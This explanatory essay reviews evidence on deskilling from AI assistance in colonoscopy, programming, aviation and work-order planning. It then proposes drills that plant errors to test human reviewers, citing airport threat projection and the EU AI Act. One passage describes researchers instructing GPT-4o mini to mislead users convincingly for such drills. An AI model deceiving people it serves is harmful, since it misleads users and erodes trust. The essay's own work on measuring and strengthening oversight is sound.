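The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four medical centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres began using software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but only on some days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

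Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years in practice.

This figure, which doctors call the adenoma detection rate, is the share of patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma. It differs from the detection rate used for plans because it doesn't measure the share of adenomas that the doctor found. The rate would fall by the same amount if doctors missed adenomas in a fifth of the patients in whom they used to find them, or if a fifth fewer patients had adenomas.

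The later group of patients was slightly younger, which would lower the adenoma detection rate, but it also included more men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, because they didn't know it for more than a third of patients.

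Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 and suggests that the extra work may explain the fall. This is a serious objection, but the total workload may have grown less than that. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, which rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, freeing the centres to take patients from the waiting list. The doctors may have been doing diagnostic colonoscopies in place of screening ones. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

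All four centres introduced the AI within three weeks of one another, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by one closer to the average.

Examinations with the AI switched on had a rate of 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%, although that difference could be due to chance. One would expect both groups' rates to fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were busier. But the figures would look the same if the doctors had become less careful and the software only partly made up for it.

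Even if AI did cause the fall, a more likely reason than loss of skill is that the doctors got used to the software's help and looked less carefully when it was off. The 734 examinations with AI come to about 39 per doctor, plus some from a start-up period that the researchers excluded. Someone with decades of experience is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after so few. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused. They call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and another without it, in random order.

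### Programmers who learned a new tool with AI

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomised trial to test whether people learn a skill while AI helps them. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to do two short programming tasks and could use instructions and web search. Half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

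The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (*p* = 0.01). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, and Anthropic reports averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, but 4.15 points is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time, though everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on debugging questions, where people had to find and explain errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Debugging is the part of the quiz closest to review. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is less reliable than the overall result, but they have a plausible explanation. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one.

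More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Experienced workers can therefore also fail to learn a new skill when they use AI. A planner with 20 years of experience with pumps might learn little about a new type of compressor if software drafts every order for it from the first day.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

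| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
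| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions, and the 86% score comes from only two people, which proves very little. Still, the people in the bottom row, who had the AI find their mistakes, spent the longest and learned the least. A planner who has a second model check every draft might learn equally little about what goes wrong in drafts.

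Other trials found both losses and gains in skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, compared with 0.74 in Shen and Tamkin's trial. Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 people by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains when the researchers took it away. In each of these trials, people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for answers, but the participants chose for themselves how to use the AI.

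Shen and Tamkin's trial lasted about an hour, and the participants had no reason to care about the Trio library afterwards. Someone who needed it for their job might pick up the missing knowledge over the following months, but they might not if the assistant kept doing the work.

### Airline pilots who could fly but lost their place

Pilots have worked with automation much longer than programmers or endoscopists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

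Casner and colleagues distinguished the hand-eye skills of reading the instruments and moving the controls from thinking skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, working out the next step and recognising a faulty instrument. A flight management computer normally does most of the navigation. Without it, the pilots had to use radio beacons and paper charts, which they had all learned to use in training but had not practised with recently.

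| Task without the automation | Errors |
|---|---|
| Keep to the assigned course by hand during arrival | 1 in 48 assignments |
| Keep to the assigned altitude by hand during arrival | 5 in 48 assignments |
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identify the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning it | 6 of 16 pilots |

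The pilots' hand-flying skills had held up well, even though only two of the 16 ever practised with all the aids off. Their navigation skills had declined, and only one pilot completed the navigation without an error. The pilots still knew how to work the old equipment, but they made mistakes when they failed to look at the chart, establish where they were and decide what had to happen next. These tasks are much closer to planning than to steering.

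The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but only nine of 16 correctly diagnosed a faulty heading indicator, and 12 followed a faulty altimeter until they had left their assigned altitude. Similarly, a reviewer could easily sense that the order for Pump A1 is odd but no longer know enough to work out why.

Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, with no earlier scores and no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had flown without automation, so their results don't prove that automation erodes thinking skills. The pilots may never have had some of those skills. Casner told Inside Science, "We're not really teaching how to plan for investigating and troubleshooting." The best support for skill loss is a 1971 study that Casner and colleagues describe, in which Mengelkoch and others trained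 pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying and tested them four months later. The pilots had kept their hand-eye skills, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. However, that study shows the effect of not flying at all, whereas pilots who use automation still see the computer navigate on every flight.

What pilots do while the computer navigates may therefore matter. About every two minutes, the researchers asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Those whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skill if they follow along with the computer and lose it if they don't. The correlation fits that explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that weaker or more distractible pilots both let their minds wander and make mistakes.

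### Does a planner who stops planning miss more errors?

A student's thesis comes closest to testing this for planning. In *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) taught 59 undergraduates to calculate headings, speeds, times and fuel for a flight with a circular slide rule. The study ran for five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 students finished. Volz randomly assigned the students to three groups. One used the slide rule every time, another used it only in the first and last sessions and used a tablet program in between, and the third alternated between the two tools.

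Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points between the first and last sessions in the group that always used the slide rule, and by 40 points in the group that mostly used the tablet (*p* = 0.045). Students seem to have forgotten more when they went longer between sessions with the slide rule. On their second use, they got 53% right after two weeks, 45% after four and 37% after eight. But the groups' scores in the final session (50%, 47% and 37%) did not differ significantly. The students had also learned the method only on the first day, so an experienced planner would very probably forget more slowly.

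Volz tested whether students could do the calculations, not whether they could find an error in someone else's. The two skills are plausibly linked. The pilots she interviewed said they let the software do exact sums but check its result themselves against a rough estimate. In one of her problems, an aircraft burns 7.5 gallons an hour on a trip of 3 hours and 20 minutes, so it needs 25 gallons. If someone enters the time as 2 hours and 20 minutes, the tablet shows 17.5. A pilot who knows that three hours alone takes more than 22 gallons will notice the error, but one who has stopped estimating may miss it.

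The radiotherapy and flight studies give mixed evidence on whether experience helps. Nealon's physicists were better than trainees at spotting a dose that missed part of the target, but experience did not predict who caught wrong margins in Court's study or how pilots performed in Layton's. None of these studies followed people as they moved from making plans to checking them, so the claim that planners who stop writing plans become worse at finding errors in them is an inference. Nobody can reliably say how many months that decline would take.

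The effect should differ by kind of error. Any mechanic knows that the alignment check comes before the test run, so a planner is unlikely to forget it. Finding an outdated seal depends less on memory than on bothering to search the engineering changes. The effect should be larger for omissions, because the reviewer has to recall the missing step. Site knowledge can go out of date even when the planner remembers it well. A planner who last visited the pump two years ago may remember that the hoist reaches it and approve the lift for that reason, although a new pipe now blocks the way.

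A department's detection rate can also fall without any reviewer getting worse. In an invented example, ten planners each catch 60% of faulty drafts. Every year one retires and is replaced by someone who has only ever reviewed software-generated drafts and catches 40%. After five years the average is 50%. If the department reviews 1,000 drafts a year and 5% are faulty, it now misses 25 faulty drafts a year instead of 20. A manager who tested the same people every year would not detect this decline, because each person's catch rate stays the same.

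### The case that reviewing is practice enough

A planner at a nuclear plant takes more than three hours to plan an average job. A reviewer who spends 15 minutes on each draft could check a dozen in that time and would see far more kinds of job, including rare ones. By this argument, reviewing is better training than planning.

That would be true if reviewers learned from each example, but they seldom find out what they missed. Volz deliberately gave her students no feedback, and those who used the slide rule every time fell to about 50% by the second session and stayed there, so repetition only kept them from getting worse. A planner who approves drafts all day and never hears how the jobs went might well be in the same situation.

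How well reviewers keep their skills probably depends more on how closely they engage with each draft than on how many they review. The programmers who questioned the AI's code and the pilots who kept their minds on the flight did better than the rest. A reviewer who works out why each step is there may keep most of a planner's skill, but one who approves batches at 30 seconds an order is unlikely to. Working through each step gives up some of the speed that makes the software worth buying.

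The opposing case is much stronger in its other claim, that some skills are no longer worth keeping. No airline suffers if pilots forget how to use a slide rule, as long as they can tell that 17.5 gallons is too little. A maintenance planner doesn't need to remember part numbers or how to fill in the database. Likewise, a fall in unaided colonoscopy performance might matter little if the AI were always on and more than made up for it. Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that their result "does not mean AI should be avoided". In the Polish centres, though, the detection rate with AI was no higher than it had been before the centres introduced it.

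Reviewers still need a planning skill if they use it to find errors that no other check would catch, or if they must plan by hand when the software is down. Estimating, spotting a missing step and knowing the site are all skills of this kind. But people may acquire them by doing the work they no longer need to do. The pilots Volz interviewed thought it vital to learn the calculations by hand first, because that was how they had learned to estimate.

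### Ways to keep planning skill

Regular manual planning is the most direct remedy, and a little evidence supports it. Volz's alternating group used the slide rule every four weeks and scored 47% at the end, almost as much as the group that used it every time, but the groups were too small to show that monthly practice is enough. Aviation regulators don't let pilots fly on instruments after six months without practice, and a plant could set a similar limit for planners. Planning one order a month by hand would take about 2% of a nuclear planner's working time.

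The choice of orders matters, since a planner who writes up the same seal replacement every month will stay good only at seal replacements. Pilots whose airline training had included practice with puzzling instruments did no better in Casner's simulator than those without it, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures. Someone should also go through the finished plan with the planner, to provide the feedback that ordinary review lacks. Managers should not assume that the exercise will be done without AI, especially if the planners have 20 orders waiting. In an early trial run, Shen and Tamkin told one group not to use AI, and about a quarter of them used it anyway, although their results had no consequences for them.

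Volz also suggests, but did not test, embedded training, which means building practice into the software people already use. For example, the program could occasionally leave the isolation steps blank and have the planner write them before it shows its own. This would take minutes instead of hours and be harder to avoid.

Drafting a plan before seeing the machine's gives the planner practice on every job, but it doubles the planning work, and four participants in the study by Hayes and colleagues who did this still repeated the software's omission. Planners could instead write down only the hazards, permits and isolation points before opening the draft, which would take less work. For Pump A1, a planner who had written "hot work" on a notepad would have a good chance of noticing that the order had no permit for it. Nobody has measured whether such a short list keeps a planner's skill up,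 and it would not help with steps the planner left off the list.

Planners have to visit the equipment to keep their site knowledge current, because planning manually at a desk does not update it. If they rotated through field work for a few days each month, they could see what has changed and hear from mechanics which orders caused trouble. None of the studies here tested rotation, and a plant that is short of planners will find it the hardest remedy to adopt.

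New planners need more than an occasional day in the field because they have no earlier skill to refresh. A plant would have to decide how many orders they should write by hand, and how many jobs they should watch, before they may approve the software's drafts. The trials with programmers suggest that new planners could use AI during this period to explain why a step is necessary, as long as they write the order themselves. This training would make them slower for months, and a manager comparing them with colleagues who accept finished drafts would see only their lower output.

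## Planting errors to test reviewers

If a plant has its planners write one work order a month by hand, it can insert errors into the drafts they review to test whether the practice helps them catch more. Researchers have inserted errors into treatment plans this way, and airports run similar tests every day when screening passengers' bags. The airport tests measure detection rates, but for X-ray images. Inserting errors during everyday review of AI-drafted plans is still only a proposal.

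### The reliance drill

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations put deliberate mistakes into the AI-generated advice their staff use at work. Staff pass the drill if they report the mistake and fail if they act on it. The closest existing practice is companies sending employees fake scam emails to see who falls for them.

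The organisation first chooses a mistake that is serious but not too obvious. Someone can then add it to the AI's output by hand or instruct the model to make it. Hunter and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to mislead the user convincingly, and it gave the wrong heart condition for a symptom that it usually identified correctly. After a risk assessment, the organisation runs the drill and checks whether it did any harm. People who fail get a warning, and those who keep failing get training. If many people fail, the organisation may have to redesign the process or stop using the AI.

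In Hunter and colleagues' healthcare example, doctors edit and send AI-drafted emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small piece of false medical information planted as a drill. The email system blocks outgoing messages during the drill, so a doctor who misses the error cannot send it. In an earlier version of the paper, Hunter and colleagues say the system could alert the doctor at that moment. Doctors can suspend drills if a message is urgent. For settings such as nuclear command and control, where misleading anyone is always too dangerous, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a separate training environment, although people may behave less naturally there.

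Hunter and colleagues also warn that drills might damage trust, since staff may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They would watch morale and hold a debriefing after each drill to explain its purpose. That probably helps someone who failed once, but is unlikely to reassure someone who thinks the results will affect their job. On cost, they argue that insurers may charge less and customers may be more confident, but accept that drills may not be worthwhile where over-reliance does little harm. They have no data on any of this, but outline a trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance.

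A failed drill also doesn't show that the reviewer over-relies on AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A doctor who misses a wrong dose in an AI draft might have written the same dose without the AI. To find out, the organisation would need to know how often doctors make that mistake on their own.

There seems to be no published account of an organisation running a reliance drill in live work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that outside testers have tested the automatic checks at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in records of agents' work. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. The paper cites clinical laboratories as a precedent. They must test samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside real patients' samples, or face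 sanctions.

The nearest recent evidence is *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment in which experts checked an AI's judgements of teaching videos, including some judgements with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct judgements. They caught 51% of the errors where the AI reported something that wasn't there, compared with 40% of those where it overlooked something. They also revised their own ratings almost as often after a correct judgement (17%) as after a planted error (21%). A drill should therefore record both whether reviewers doubt the draft and what they do about an error.

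### Threats that airports add to real bags

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these added images, which 728 security officers saw over four years at one European airport. About 2.9% of bags had one. When an officer pressed the button to report a threat, the system immediately showed whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the officer had to examine the bag again without it.

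A baggage screener who misses a fake image of a bomb does no harm, because the bag contains no bomb. But a planted error in a work order is part of the instructions, so a crew will follow it unless someone stops the order.

Buser and colleagues tested whether scores on artificial threats reflect real performance by comparing them with results from covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items past the officers. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of finding the item. Officers found 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower share than they found of the artificial threats. The scores are therefore useful for comparing officers, but they overstate how many real threats an officer would find.

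Reliable scores also require a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than luck. Reaching 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication, took an average of 125 images per officer in each half-year. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend if the result has consequences for the officer, took 214. They could not measure false alarms, because officers reject many bags for other reasons, such as bottles of liquid.

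### Why people miss rare errors

Airports add artificial threats partly because real ones are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, found that people searching cluttered pictures for a target were much less accurate when it seldom appeared. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found the same pattern in a game where players search for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

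People may stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) notes that when targets are rare, people are usually less likely both to detect one and to raise a false alarm, and that they spend less time on pictures without a target.

If the same happens with plans, better drafts will make reviewers worse at finding the remaining errors. Reviewers may still miss fewer errors overall, as in the earlier example of the plant that bought drafting software.

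The review time needed to catch each error rises sharply, though. Suppose the share of faulty orders falls from 10% to 1%, and the detection rate falls from 70% to 30%. If each review takes 15 minutes, reviewing 1,000 orders takes 250 hours in both cases. The plant first catches 70 faulty orders in that time, or one every three and a half hours, but later catches only three, or one every 83 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of checking very accurate output can rise for this reason, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors must be paid more to stay vigilant as the AI improves.

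The players in the game seemed to adjust to how often each item appeared, which suggests that reviewers could miss a rare kind of error even if faulty orders are common. Planners who often see wrong labour codes will probably keep checking labour codes. A missing isolation step that turns up once in 2,000 orders would be rarer than the items that players found 27% of the time.

These results may not apply to plans, because finding a knife in a picture takes seconds and involves no parts lists or phone calls. A planner who has to fill in a checklist may also keep looking when errors are rare. But if reviewers of plans do miss more errors when errors are rare, planting some could help. With 10 real faulty orders in 1,000, adding 20 planted ones would raise the faulty share from 1% to almost 3%, about the same as the share of airport bags with artificial threats.

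### A drill for work orders

Suppose a planner reviews 1,000 orders a year, and the plant inserts an error into 20 of them at irregular intervals. The errors should cover all three kinds, so that a good result on obvious mistakes doesn't hide a poor result on the others. The table shows an invented result.

| Where the error is visible | Example | Planted | Found | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
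| In the plan itself | The alignment check comes after the test run | 6 | 6 | 61–100% |
| Against a document or record | The order lists the old seal | 8 | 6 | 41–93% |
| To someone who knows the site | The hoist cannot reach the pump | 6 | 2 | 10–70% |
| All kinds | | 20 | 14 | 48–85% |

An experienced planner should write the errors, preferably from mistakes that have happened at the plant. Some should be omissions. For Pump A1, the planner could delete the hot-work permit or the step that drains the casing. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers with 100 planted errors in research papers, reports that the first attempt failed and that good errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes.

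Site errors are the hardest to plant because installing an obstruction, such as a pipe, just for a test is impractical. The planner has to find a real obstruction and write a work order that ignores it. The result is useful only if the reviewer had a fair chance of discovering the obstruction through a walkdown or a phone call.

The database should block the release of a seeded order to a crew, whatever the reviewer does. Relying on someone to remember which orders are fake would be much riskier. The correct version should be ready so that the real job can start on time, and at least two people should have the list of seeded errors in case one is away. The plant also has to remove seeded orders from its history, or software that copies past orders may put the old seal into next year's drafts.

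A detection should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted error. If that error is a wrong seal, sending the order back over a labour code doesn't count. Recording whether the reviewer opened the parts list also helps, because a reviewer who never opened it needs a different remedy from one who read it and didn't recognise the problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who no longer does so has probably stopped reviewing.

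The other 980 orders show how often the planner raises false alarms. Suppose the planner flags 60 of them, and a colleague checks the flags and finds 15 faulty orders and 45 correct ones. If the planner catches 70% of real errors, as with the planted ones, there were 15 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 21 faulty orders, and the planner missed about six. The planner wrongly flagged 45 of the remaining 959 correct orders, so the specificity is about 95%.

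The estimate of escaped errors is rough. About three faulty orders would have escaped at a detection rate of 85%, but 16 would have escaped at 48%. The estimate also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

### Why 20 planted errors are too few

The uncertainty in a detection rate depends on the number of planted errors. If *p* is the share found and *n* is the number planted, then

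standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.10

The table's range of 48% to 85% comes from Wilson's method, which is more accurate for small samples than taking two standard errors on each side of 70%. That simpler calculation would give 50% to 90%. With the table's range, the planner could be missing anywhere from about one in seven errors to about half.

With so few planted errors, the plant would probably not notice a modest decline. Suppose a planner's true detection rate falls from 70% to 60% over a year, so the planner would be expected to find 12 of the 20 errors instead of 14. A planner still at 70% would find 12 or fewer errors 23% of the time, and one at 60% would find 14 or more errors 25% of the time.

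The next table assumes the same number of planted errors in each of two years. The last column gives the approximate chance that the difference between the years would be statistically significant.

| Errors planted each year | 95% interval if reviewers find 70% | Chance of detecting a fall to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48–85% | 10% |
| 50 | 56–81% | 18% |
| 100 | 60–78% | 32% |
| 200 | 63–76% | 55% |
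| 400 | 65–74% | 84% |

A planner who reviews 1,000 orders a year could not do useful work if 400 of them contained planted errors. Combining the results of ten planners, with 20 errors each, would instead give the plant slightly better than an even chance of noticing a decline in the group's performance. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) similarly advises airports to aggregate data before drawing conclusions. Twenty errors would probably be enough to reveal a drop in detection from 70% to 30%.

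Hunter and colleagues' rate of one draft in a thousand would produce even less data. A doctor who reviewed 40 drafts a day would see a planted error about every five weeks and would need about two years to see 20. That may be enough to remind doctors to read carefully, but it would reveal very little about how well any one doctor catches errors.

A single missed error is a poor reason to label a planner over-reliant on AI. A planner who catches 90% of errors has an 88% chance of missing at least one of 20 planted errors (1 − 0.9²⁰). Plant staff can explain the missed error to the planner without treating it as a failure.

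### Tests that reviewers recognise

Reviewers who know a drill is under way are likely to read more carefully than usual, so the drill will overstate their normal detection rate. That may be one reason the physicists in Gopan's studies caught a larger share of errors in mock charts than at work. An employer should tell staff that drills take place, partly because they will find out anyway, but it can keep the dates secret. It should also avoid giving the same error to planners who share an office, since the first to find it will probably mention it to the others.

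Planted errors can also be too easy. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 security officers images from their airport's system. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at a different angle from everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to spot, but without it the share of threats that officers missed would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Simple bags had a much larger effect, and the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers excluded them.

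For work orders, this suggests that choosing difficult orders matters more than making planted errors look perfectly natural. A wrong seal is much easier to notice in an order with three parts than in one with forty. Another problem is that the errors a model makes on instruction may not resemble those it makes by accident.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. Detection rates rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, but the researchers could not tell whether the officers had become more skilled or had seen the same images too often. If a plant reuses last year's errors, its managers could easily mistake reviewers' familiarity with those errors for improved skill.

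Other biases can make a drill understate how many errors reviewers catch. A planner may correct the seal without reporting it, which would count as a miss unless someone compared the two versions of the order. The planted errors may also be harder to spot than real ones, particularly if the person who writes them wants colleagues to miss them.

Drills could make reviewers less careful with real errors. Buser and colleagues warn that security officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no artificial threat. A planner who finds a planted error might similarly approve the corrected order without reading the rest, so the corrected order should get another full review.

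### What the EU AI Act requires

Drills measure whether human oversight works, while the European Union's AI Act mostly regulates the conditions for it. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

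These duties cover only high-risk systems. The Act lists certain uses as high-risk, including hiring, and also covers AI in some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Software that helps recruiters choose candidates is likely to count as high-risk, and radiotherapy planning software may count as a medical device. An ordinary work-order assistant probably isn't high-risk unless it is a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water, or assigns jobs according to workers' behaviour or personal traits.

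The duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Hunter and colleagues cite a draft of Article 14 as a reason companies might have to test for over-reliance. But neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires anyone to measure one. The Act does require suppliers to state how accurate the AI itself is. A company could probably meet the requirement on automation bias with good training and a suitable screen design, without finding out how many errors its reviewers miss. EU aviation rules go further by requiring extra training for security officers who find too few of the artificial threats.
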